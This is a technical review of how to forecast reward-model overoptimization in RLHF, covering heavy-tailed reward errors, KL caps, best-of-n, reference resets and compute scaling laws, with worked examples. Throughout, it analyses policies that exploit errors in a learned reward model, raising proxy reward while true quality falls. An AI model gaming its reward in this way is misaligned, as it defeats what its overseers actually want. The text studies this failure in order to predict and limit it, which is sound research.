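Kwa and colleagues expect trouble when developers cap KL or adjust the penalty to hit a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. At fixed KL, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once proxy reward is large, it loses less by lowering quality.

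With the 1/s³ tail, a policy at 8 nats that gives exploits 1% of the time can raise its average proxy reward from 15 to 15,000 by switching from exploits that score above 1,000 to exploits that score above a million. The switch uses about 0.2 nats. Taking those nats from ordinary quality keeps KL divergence at 8 nats and lowers gold reward by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The policy can repeat this trade until it runs out of higher scores or of quality to give up. Kwa and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that gold reward probably ends up near its starting level. Repeated trades like this could make gold reward fall steadily while KL divergence stays flat.

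If the penalty coefficient λ is fixed instead, KL is still limited to the gain in proxy reward divided by λ, but that limit is no cap if the gain is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues think that proxy reward and KL would then more likely both grow without limit, so gold reward could grow too. A bounded or light-tailed reward function would rule out the problem.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that gold reward under best-of-n similarly returns to its starting level when the error has a power-law tail. The remaining gain in gold reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the winning score. If the share of errors above s falls as 1/s³, the winning score grows roughly with the cube root of n, so drawing a thousand times as many samples reduces the remaining gain to about a tenth. With normally distributed error, gold reward keeps improving, but very slowly.

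### Overoptimization with light tails

Light tails alone do not guarantee that gold reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues proved that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and gold reward, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

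Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a case of such dependence. Responses are either correct or incorrect, and the reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct responses score higher on average, but incorrect ones vary more. With few draws, the higher average decides which response wins. With many draws, the wider spread does, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. The turnover comes at roughly

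n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

For a difference of 1 in the means and 0.3 in the standard deviations, n is about 260, or 4.6 nats.

Accuracy falls below the reference policy's accuracy here, which is worse than the outcome Kwa and colleagues expect from heavy tails. A forecaster therefore can't assume that gold reward will stay at or above its starting level, even with a light-tailed reward model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption and classifies the resulting effects by their strength.

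### Measured tails, and the lower end

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

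They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise average reward by about 0.02, so the sequence doesn't provide the large reward gain at small KL divergence that the theorem describes. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so better ones may exist.

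Later evidence also suggests that reward-model scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and the upper tails are close to a truncated normal distribution. To study heavy-tailed rewards in RLHF, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) creates them artificially by raising scores to the eighth power and keeping their sign. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would pick the same ones, but it can change the outcome of KL-penalized training.

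Tail estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tails to the scores of a toxicity classifier. The fits indicated very heavy tails, but not after Zhou converted the scores from probabilities to log-odds. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model appeared to change the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or check whether their estimates were stable.

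These tests mostly concern high scores, which determine how far proxy reward can rise, but the floor depends on the low end of gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* defines a heavy tail only for the upper end. The theorem also holds for the lower end, so gold reward with a heavy lower tail could fall without limit at almost no KL. Starling's scores on the Llama texts were skewed toward low values, and *BEACON* (2025), which models scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal, shows a prompt with mostly high scores and a few very low outliers. Neither observation establishes a heavy tail, but they suggest that a σ taken from the standard deviation may be too small, which would put the floor too high.

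A forecaster can check the assumption behind a lower bound on gold reward by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them with the gold model, but only if KL is low enough. With a KL of K nats, a policy can confine itself to a set of responses whose total probability under the reference policy is e^(−K). At 8 nats, that is about one response in 3,000, so a sample of 10,000 will contain a few of them. At 20 nats, it is about one in 485 million. If KL levels off at 20 nats, the lower bound depends on an assumption about responses too rare to sample, unless the gold reward has a lowest possible score.

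## Training steps as the axis

Every training log records the number of steps, which keeps rising even when KL stops growing. A forecaster can convert steps into d and keep the 2022 law, or drop d and fit gold reward to steps directly. Either way, the forecast depends on how far the policy moves per step, which varies considerably between training setups.

### Putting steps into the 2022 law

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, t. The distance d = √KL therefore grew roughly as ct, where c is the distance gained per step. We would expect this if successive updates pushed the policy in about the same direction. If the updates pointed in random directions, the total change would grow only with √t, and KL with t.

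Substituting d = ct into the reinforcement-learning law gives

R(t) = ct(α − β log(ct)).

Gold reward now peaks at t = e^(α/β − 1)/c and returns to its starting level at t = e^(α/β)/c, about 2.7 times as many steps. It then falls indefinitely at an increasing rate, because the slope c(α − β − β log(ct)) keeps getting more negative.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4 from earlier, and c = 0.01, gold reward peaks at 1.8 around step 450 and returns to zero by step 1,220. At step 10,000, the formula predicts a gold reward 84 standard deviations below the start, at a KL of 10,000 nats. The policy in the earlier example that always gives the same 300-token response has a KL of only 300 nats. Linear growth of d would reach that KL near step 1,730, and it can't continue indefinitely.

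A simple curve that levels off is

d(t) = d_max(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where d_max is the height of the plateau and τ sets how long the approach takes. The policy covers 63% of the distance in τ steps and 95% in 3τ. Early growth is nearly linear, with c = d_max/τ. Gold reward then settles at

R = d_max(α − β log d_max).

If d_max is less than e^(α/β − 1), gold reward climbs to this level and never falls. If d_max is greater, gold reward peaks and then declines to this level.

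With d_max = 8 (64 nats) and τ = 800, the saturating curve starts out with the same c of 0.01 as the linear one:

| Step | d, linear | Gold reward, linear | d, saturating | Gold reward, saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.8 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.79 | 5.7 | 1.73 |
| 3,000 | 30 | −10.8 | 7.8 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −84.2 | 8.0 | 1.35 |

The two forecasts differ by less than 0.1 over the first 200 steps, which measurement noise could easily hide, but by more than 85 at step 10,000. Plotting log KL against log t shows which curve applies. A slope near 2 means steady movement, a slope near 1 means random drift, and a slope near zero means a plateau.

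The saturating forecast still assumes that gold reward depends only on d. Fitting gold reward directly to t drops that assumption, but the forecaster must then check the result against the lower bound on gold reward. If KL stays at 64 nats and gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, average gold reward cannot fall more than 11.3 below its starting value. A forecast that followed the linear column would cross that lower bound around step 3,060, so it must be wrong after that step and possibly earlier.

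### What a step leaves out

The constant c depends on the learning rate. With Adam, each update moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly halves c and doubles the number of steps to the peak. If the rate decays linearly to zero over T steps, d is proportional to t − t²/(2T), which flattens even without a KL penalty. Using the sum of the learning rates so far as the axis corrects for this as long as the updates keep their direction. Larger batches also tend to increase c because less noisy gradients point more consistently in the same direction.

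PPO and GRPO also clip updates. They compare a response's current probability with its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio between the two passes a set limit, the algorithm no longer pushes the probability further in that direction. *Scaling Up RL* set the limits on this ratio at 0.8 and 1.4. Two runs with equal learning rates but different limits can change the policy by different amounts per step.

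The word "step" is ambiguous. *Scaling Up RL* divided each batch of 256 into four parts and made one gradient update on each, so a round of generating responses contains four updates. The paper's introduction mentions stable training over hundreds of thousands of steps. The project used 16,000 GPU-hours, or 500 hours on 32 GPUs, which leaves at most 18 seconds per step. That is very little time to generate 16 long responses to every prompt in a batch, so the steps counted in the introduction are probably not rounds of generation. Two of the later stages also doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32, which changed what a step was partway through training.

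Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy after the same number of steps, although gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy's gold reward must therefore have peaked at a later step. While KL is still growing, it is a better axis than steps for comparing policies of different sizes. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and they acknowledge that other settings might produce different trends.

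Step counts may carry over very little from one training run to another, as an example from image generation shows. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) used PPO to speed up diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in stages. It trained a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to do in 5 stages what the original does in 50. The proxy reward was the similarity between the two models' final images, measured by image-recognition networks whose weights stayed fixed.

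In runs of 20 epochs, every reward of this kind peaked between epochs 12 and 17. Tighkhorshid and colleagues place the start of overoptimization there, because later training kept the reward high without improving the images. When they trained well beyond the planned length, the images deteriorated and developed artifacts that the reward did not penalize. The images were not necessarily at their best when the proxy reward peaked. The researchers chose the length of training using a separate measure of image quality on held-out prompts.

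They warn that the 12–17 epoch window is specific to this setup. On a second model, which generates 64-by-64-pixel images, the same rewards remained useful for longer. They attribute the delay to the smaller space of possible images, but any of several other differences between the setups could have shifted the onset. An epoch in the Stable Diffusion runs consisted of 16 generated images and 8 updates, as calculated from the listed settings, while an epoch on the smaller images consisted of 32 images and 4 updates. Only the second setup had a KL penalty.

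Within one run, performance can peak at different steps for different prompts. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, using a rule-based reward for correct answers and formatting. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% by step 250 and reached 87.9% by step 1,000. The later changes are only about a percentage point, but they suggest that accuracy on hard prompts can peak before the average does.

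### Reference resets and accumulated distance

Resets turn a plateau back into growth. The procedure is as follows.

1. The reference policy starts as a copy of the initial model, and KL rises until the penalty balances the reward.
2. After a fixed number of steps, or when progress stops, the developer overwrites the reference with a copy of the current policy. The measured KL drops to zero. The policy has not changed, so its gold reward has not changed either.
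3. Training continues against the same reward model. The penalty is now zero, so the policy moves away from the new reference until the two forces balance again.

Ackermann and colleagues usually reset every 200 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* also cleared the optimizer's state at each reset, which discards its running averages of past gradients.

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances that the policy covers in successive segments, each measured from that segment's own reference. The accumulated distance is

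D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k.

If every segment levels off at the same distance s, D grows by s per segment. Over many segments, D again grows linearly, with c equal to s divided by the number of steps between resets. For s = 0.71 and a reset every 200 steps, c is 0.0035. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the linear forecast puts the peak after about 1,270 steps. Without resets, the same penalty would have held the policy at d = 0.71, well short of the peak.

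Accumulated distance, D, measures the length of the path, which can be greater than d, the distance from the start. The five segments of 0.71 in the earlier example added up to d = 3.54 because they all went in the same direction. If each segment had instead changed an independent feature of the responses, the KL values would add, giving 2.5 nats and d = 1.58. The policy could also move back toward the starting model, which would reduce d while D kept growing. The 2022 law uses distance from the starting model, so a forecaster should check that D is close to the square root of KL to that model before using D in the law.

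### The formula for k iterations

Gao and colleagues derived a formula for a related procedure, in which developers periodically collect new human feedback and train a new reward model. Suppose that a run covers a total distance d in k equal iterations. They assume that α and β stay the same and that distances add. Each iteration then starts again at the beginning of the curve and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

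R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, βd·log k, moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, five iterations move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 22.4 and raise it from 1.8 to 9.0. The term contains β but not α, so retraining does not reduce losses from simple noise in the reward model.

This formula assumes a retrained reward model, which a reference reset alone does not provide. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in gold reward as a result of the policy's responses moving away from the reward model's training data. Training a new reward model on judgments of the current responses brings them into that data, so it makes sense for the curve to start again. A reference reset replaces only the model from which KL is measured, so immediately afterwards the policy's responses are as far from the old reward model's training data as before.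 Adding βd·log k to the forecast for such a run would include a gain from new feedback when none was collected.

Even with retraining, the formula breaks down for large k, because the law's infinite slope at the origin makes the predicted gold reward grow without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per iteration, which they leave to further research. One way to estimate where it fails is to use the upper limit on gold reward, σ√(2·KL). With the made-up coefficients, σ = 1 and a total of 20 nats, the formula exceeds that limit once k reaches 13.

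### What resets did to gold reward

In theory, resets without retraining should only weaken the penalty, from λ to λ/k after k completed segments. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, trained proxy reward models on the labels, and trained policies from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

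They compared a run of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with λ = 0.06 and no resets to one with λ = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. Five segments at 0.3 should lead to the same optimum as one long run at 0.06. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was significantly higher in the run with resets. No other fixed penalty they tried matched the resets. Lowering λ to λ/2, λ/3 and so on at the steps where the other run had its resets helped but did not close the gap.

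Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training ending in a flatter region, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely alter the proxy reward. After each reset, proxy reward rises quickly and then settles, while the gradient spikes and then shrinks as the policy reaches this region. In the Pythia run, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own summaries during this phase, without being retrained. So a reset run seems to recover some of the accuracy that the formula for k iterations attributes to retraining.

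That does not justify using a scaled-down βd·log k term. In another comparison, the researchers trained the Pythia model for 1,500 steps with different intervals between resets. Longer intervals gave more gold reward at a given KL. The formula would predict the opposite, since shorter intervals mean more iterations over the same distance. Intervals of 400 steps required too many resources, so the researchers settled on 200.

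The benefit also varied with the task and the model. The summarization percentages below are the shares of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses.

| Task and policy | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
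| Summarization, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summarization, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early based on training results, so they had less time to benefit from resets. Still, a forecaster who assumed the first row's gain for every run would be wrong about most of the others. The safest procedure is to fit the curve to runs with the same reset interval, penalty and reward model as the run being forecast.

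### Long plateaus that end

NVIDIA's runs suggest caution in treating a flat curve over steps as a sign that training has converged. *Scaling Up RL* describes eight runs in sequence, each continuing from an earlier one, at a constant learning rate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* calls this method prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL.

Validation scores fell toward the end of the first run. The researchers reset the reference policy and the optimizer and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. During the third run, responses suddenly became much longer because the model had begun to repeat its answers without stopping. A penalty for unfinished responses corrected this in the fourth and fifth runs, but progress then leveled off. Scores rose again in the sixth and seventh runs, after the researchers did two more resets and doubled the number of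 responses per prompt.

Extending the first run's decline or the fifth run's plateau would have given a wrong forecast in both cases. The second run is the clearest evidence for resets because the setup otherwise stayed the same, though it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer. The extra responses may explain the change in the sixth and seventh runs. None of these runs used a learned reward model, so they don't show how gold reward would change over the same length of training.

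A plateau can also end without intervention, but only after an enormous number of steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO developed, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Their central quantity is coverage, the average number of responses one must draw from a policy to see an optimal one, so lower is better. A policy that gives an optimal response one time in six has a coverage of 6.

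For every error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with one prompt, rewards no higher than 1, and a starting model whose coverage is at most 6, on which REINFORCE improves the average reward at every step. But in the first phase, the probability of the optimal response collapses, and coverage rises to a value C that grows like e^(constant/√ε). Getting within ε of the best possible reward, and staying there, then takes a number of steps at least proportional to C/(a√ε), where a is the learning rate. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly squares C. Best-of-n would find the optimal response after a handful of draws from the starting model.

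The collapse is possible because REINFORCE adjusts each response in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. Suppose a policy ends up giving a response with reward 0.95 almost always, and the best response, with reward 1, one time in a million. With a learning rate of 0.2, the log-odds of the best response rise by only 0.00000002 per step at first, and the policy needs about 50 million steps to switch to the best response. Halfway through, the best response has a probability of just two in a million and average reward has risen by less than a ten-millionth, so no curve fitted to the steps so far would predict the later improvement.

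Huang and colleagues use exact gradients, computed over all possible responses, so the delay doesn't come from sampling noise. In a real run, a batch of a few thousand responses would hardly ever contain the best one, which could make the delay even longer. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the optimal response has become exponentially rare.

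Resets allow a strong penalty without this limit on progress. If training solves every segment exactly, the gap to the best reward after k segments is at most λ·log(coverage of the starting model)/k. With λ = 1 and a coverage of 6, that is 0.018 after 100 segments. Huang and colleagues also prove a version for segments that training solves only approximately. On the hard problem, a simplified PPO with resets needs roughly on the order of 1/ε³ steps, while REINFORCE needs exponentially many.

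The theorem shows that a flat stretch does not prove convergence, but it applies to a problem designed to be difficult. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to occur in practice too, because their construction is so simple. Their analysis also uses a single true reward, with no proxy. In RLHF, the response that training eventually discovers would be the one with the highest proxy reward, and it might exploit an error in the reward model. If it did, gold reward would fall when the plateau ended, and a reset that ended the plateau sooner would do harm. The summarization experiments showed no such harm, but they covered at most 1,500 steps.

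Best-of-n sampling can help check whether a run that has plateaued has converged. The forecaster draws perhaps 100 responses per prompt from the original model and compares the highest proxy reward among them with the trained policy's average. If the original model's best responses score higher, training has made some better-scoring responses rare, and the run has not converged. If they do not, the result is less informative, because 100 draws will usually miss a response that the original model gives one time in 10,000. Scoring the best responses with the gold model too would show whether relearning them would be an improvement.

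## Training compute as the axis

Training compute is the total arithmetic in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) or approximated in GPU-hours. Unlike a step count, it reflects batch size, response length and model size, and it is the quantity developers budget for. However, the best-tested compute laws predict success on problems with checkable answers, and their curves cannot rise and then fall.

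### A formula for compute

Each training step uses compute to generate responses, score them and update the policy. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Training on a token takes about 6, because computing the gradient takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. This gives the usual approximation for transformer training compute, C = 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) also cites this approximation.

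Suppose a run has t steps, with m responses per step and L tokens per response. The policy has N parameters and the reward model has N_RM. Generation then costs 2N per token, scoring costs 2N_RM, and one pass of updates costs 6N, so

C ≈ t × m × L × (8N + 2N_RM).

This estimate leaves out the prompt tokens and the extra compute that attention uses in long texts. A KL penalty adds 2N FLOPs per token for running the reference policy, and PPO often trains another model to estimate expected reward.

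For an 8-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, with 768 responses of 1,000 tokens each, a step takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Generation and scoring each account for 20% and the update for 60%. Several changes to this setup raise compute without adding a step:

| Change | Compute per step | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses twice as long | 2× | Longer text to score and learn from |
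| Twice as many responses | 2× | Less noisy gradient |
| Second pass of updates on each batch | 1.6× | Policy usually moves further per step |
| Reward model 10 times as large | 2.8× | Different proxy, so different α and β |
| Policy 5 times as large | 4.2× | Different policy |

Generation takes a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOPs. A typical run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 64 GPUs to generate responses and 16 to update the policy. Generation took 80% of the GPUs, although by the formula, it accounts for only a quarter of the FLOPs when scoring takes almost no compute. A model generates text one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a finished response.

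If the settings stay fixed during a run, compute is proportional to steps, so switching axes only rescales the chart's horizontal axis. Compute becomes useful when settings change partway through or when a forecaster compares different runs, though runs with equal compute may still differ in how much they optimize the policy against the reward model.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the same compute budget among problems per batch, responses per problem and update steps, using three base models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. They measured compute by the number of responses, since nobody can reliably predict response lengths before a run. Policies trained with few responses per problem improved quickly and then leveled off, while those trained with more improved for longer. The best number of responses per problem rose with the budget before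 saturating, and in one set of experiments 2,048 did no better than 512.

They also found that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Suppose a developer follows this rule with a budget of eight million responses. One run takes 8,000 steps with 1,000 responses each, and another takes 1,000 steps with 8,000 each. The second run has a learning rate 2.8 times as high but an eighth as many steps, so its learning rates add up to 35% of the first run's total. If the updates keep pointing in the same direction, the second policy moves about a third as far. The two runs could therefore end on opposite sides of the gold-reward peak after using the same compute.

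### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours developing ScaleRL, a training recipe whose results they could predict from the early part of a run. They trained policies to solve mathematics problems, with no KL penalty. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the pass rate, the share of responses that were correct.

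They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If g is the share of the gain made so far, the formula is equivalent to

g/(1 − g) = (C/C_mid)^B.

Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the odds g/(1 − g) by 2^B. With B = 1.7, the policy has achieved 50% of the gain at C_mid, 76% at twice that compute and 91% at four times.

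The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the pass rates from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. They left out the first 1,500 hours because pass rates rise almost linearly then and do not follow the sigmoid. They then continued training to 100,000 hours, and the measured pass rates stayed close to the extended curve. A new fit to the whole run gave A = 0.655 and B = 1.56. The change in A is within the margin of 0.02 they had estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

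The forecast succeeded, but it covered only the flattest part of the curve. C_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours, so the fitted curve had already reached 93% of the total gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The pass rate could rise by at most three percentage points over the second half of the run.

A power law, A − D/C^B, would have done worse than the sigmoid. Fitted to the same range, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but that dropped to 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with both starting points.

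How well the sigmoid fit also depended on the training recipe. The researchers' baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's published recipe became unstable after about 6,000. Instability often came with responses that hit the length limit. Once 10–15% of responses hit it, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Pass rates can therefore decline with more compute even when the reward is correct, and a sigmoid fitted early in training will not predict the decline.

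Nor did all stable runs follow one curve. The last column here comes from putting the fitted values into the formula:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Share of gain at 5,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 responses per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 79% |
| Same, with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 18% |
| 8B model, batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 21% |
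| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 57% |

Longer responses and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A developer who compared the first and third runs at 5,000 GPU-hours would probably choose the one with the lower ceiling. Plotting runs against compute does not correct for this, so each combination of settings needs its own fit.

### Later tests of compute laws

The log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, is a simpler alternative to the sigmoid. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding, fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350. Training for 75% more steps nearly doubled the compute, partly because responses had grown longer.

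Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run leveled off and followed the sigmoid law better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning tests. The paper proves, for a simplified model of training, that both laws are good approximations over a short enough range of compute. A close fit to early data therefore gives little reason to prefer either law for a long forecast.

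The same measurements can give different ceilings on different axes. For the mixed run's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the sigmoid's ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers fitted it against GPU-hours and 38.0% when they used steps. The score at step 200 was 36.7%, so the GPU-hours fit left room for almost 12 more points of improvement and the steps fit about one. If compute were an exact power of the step count, the two ceilings would agree, because converting between the axes would change only B and C_mid. Small departures from a power law were enough to produce this gap. The ceilings for the other four tests differed by at most about three points.

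Zheng and colleagues worked at a larger scale, but with small game-playing agents instead of language models. They trained agents in Starpilot and Craftax, two games with program-generated levels. For each compute budget, they trained networks of several sizes and estimated the best achievable performance. The curve through these estimates is called the compute-optimal frontier.

The researchers found that average game score was hard to extrapolate because a game's points need not track progress in learning, so they used Elo ratings instead. Two agents played the same levels, the agent with the higher score won each level, and the win rates determined the ratings. In both games, Elo rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Reward-model scores may have a similar advantage over game scores, because the difference between two reward-model scores already estimates the log-odds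 that one response is preferred to another.

The researchers fitted the law between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, its prediction was about 40 Elo points too high in one game and about 40 too low in the other. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. The law adds 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, so an 80-point shortfall means the agents reached the ratings it predicts for less than half the compute they used.

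The Craftax frontier also did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOPs but worse at 3 × 10¹⁴. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that agents first learned to fight enemies, then gave up that skill while learning to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Agents replacing one skill with another would have needed little extra network capacity, so the smaller network would have had the advantage because it saw more of the game for the same compute. The agents' success rates at the two skills support this account. The researchers conclude that predictable scaling laws may not exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

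A language model could similarly switch from writing better answers to exploiting its reward model. A compute scaling law fitted only to data from before the switch would not predict it.

### What a compute law for gold reward would need

ScaleRL does not by itself forecast overoptimization, for two reasons. First, its reward came from a program that checked the final answer, so there was no learned proxy and no separate gold reward. Second, its sigmoid can only rise, if A is above R₀, or only fall, if A is below. If it were fitted to gold reward before the peak, it would predict a plateau where gold reward actually falls. The log-linear law would predict that gold reward keeps rising.

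Measured reward can improve while other kinds of quality stall or decline, so a single rising curve may not be enough to judge a training run. Khatri and colleagues found that small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out training problems continued to rise. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on mathematics raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 75.5% to 87.4% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 66.2% to 59.6%. Neither case involves overoptimization of a learned reward model.

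One solution is to convert compute into d and use the 2022 law, as with steps. This fails in the same way when KL stops growing. Another is to fit two curves, one for proxy reward and one for the gap between proxy and gold:

gold reward(C) = proxy reward(C) − gap(C).

Gold reward peaks when the gap between proxy and gold reward starts to grow faster than proxy reward. Suppose proxy reward and the gap are both sigmoids starting at zero with B = 1.5. Proxy reward has a ceiling of 3 and reaches half of it at 1,000 GPU-hours. The gap has a ceiling of 2.5 and reaches half of it at 10,000 GPU-hours.

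| GPU-hours | Proxy reward | Gap | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| 3,500 | 2.60 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 100,000 | 3.00 | 2.42 | 0.57 |

Gold reward peaks near 3,500 GPU-hours and eventually settles at 0.5. At 1,000 hours the gap is only 0.08, so a forecaster with data up to that point could say very little about its eventual size. At least some of the fitting runs would have to continue past the peak.

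If KL is flat, the lower bound on gold reward also limits the gap. In the earlier example with KL at 8 nats, that bound was 4 below the starting value, so with a proxy ceiling of 3, the gap's ceiling is at most 7.

The gap between the two rewards is meaningful only if they are on the same scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy scores after training so that the implied preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They still could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy reward, and their fits underestimated it at high KL. The gap also depended on training settings and was larger in runs with a KL penalty. Splitting gold reward into two curves is therefore worthwhile only if the gap is easier to predict than gold reward itself.

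### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for their 6-billion-parameter policy as for their 1.2-billion-parameter one, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The larger policy took more steps to reach its peak. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training.

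With equal batches and response lengths, and a small reward model, each training step takes five times as much compute for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one. The larger policy also needs more steps to reach its peak gold reward, so it peaks at more than five times the compute. A chart of gold reward against compute would make it seem much more resistant to overoptimization, even though most of the difference comes from the compute used per step.

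Extending this to a far larger policy requires a rule for how distance per step depends on size, and two sizes cannot establish one. Suppose that the 6-billion-parameter policy covers 20% less distance per step than the smaller one. For a 600-billion-parameter policy, the peak then comes at

- 625 times the smallest policy's compute, if the slowdown stops at 6 billion parameters;
- about 1,200 times, if distance per step falls as a power of size;
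- about 2,200 times, if it falls in proportion to the logarithm of size.

All three rules fit both measured sizes exactly. They also depend on the peak staying at the same KL across a further hundredfold increase in size, the reward model staying small, and the developer keeping the same learning rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring more sizes could reveal trends they missed.

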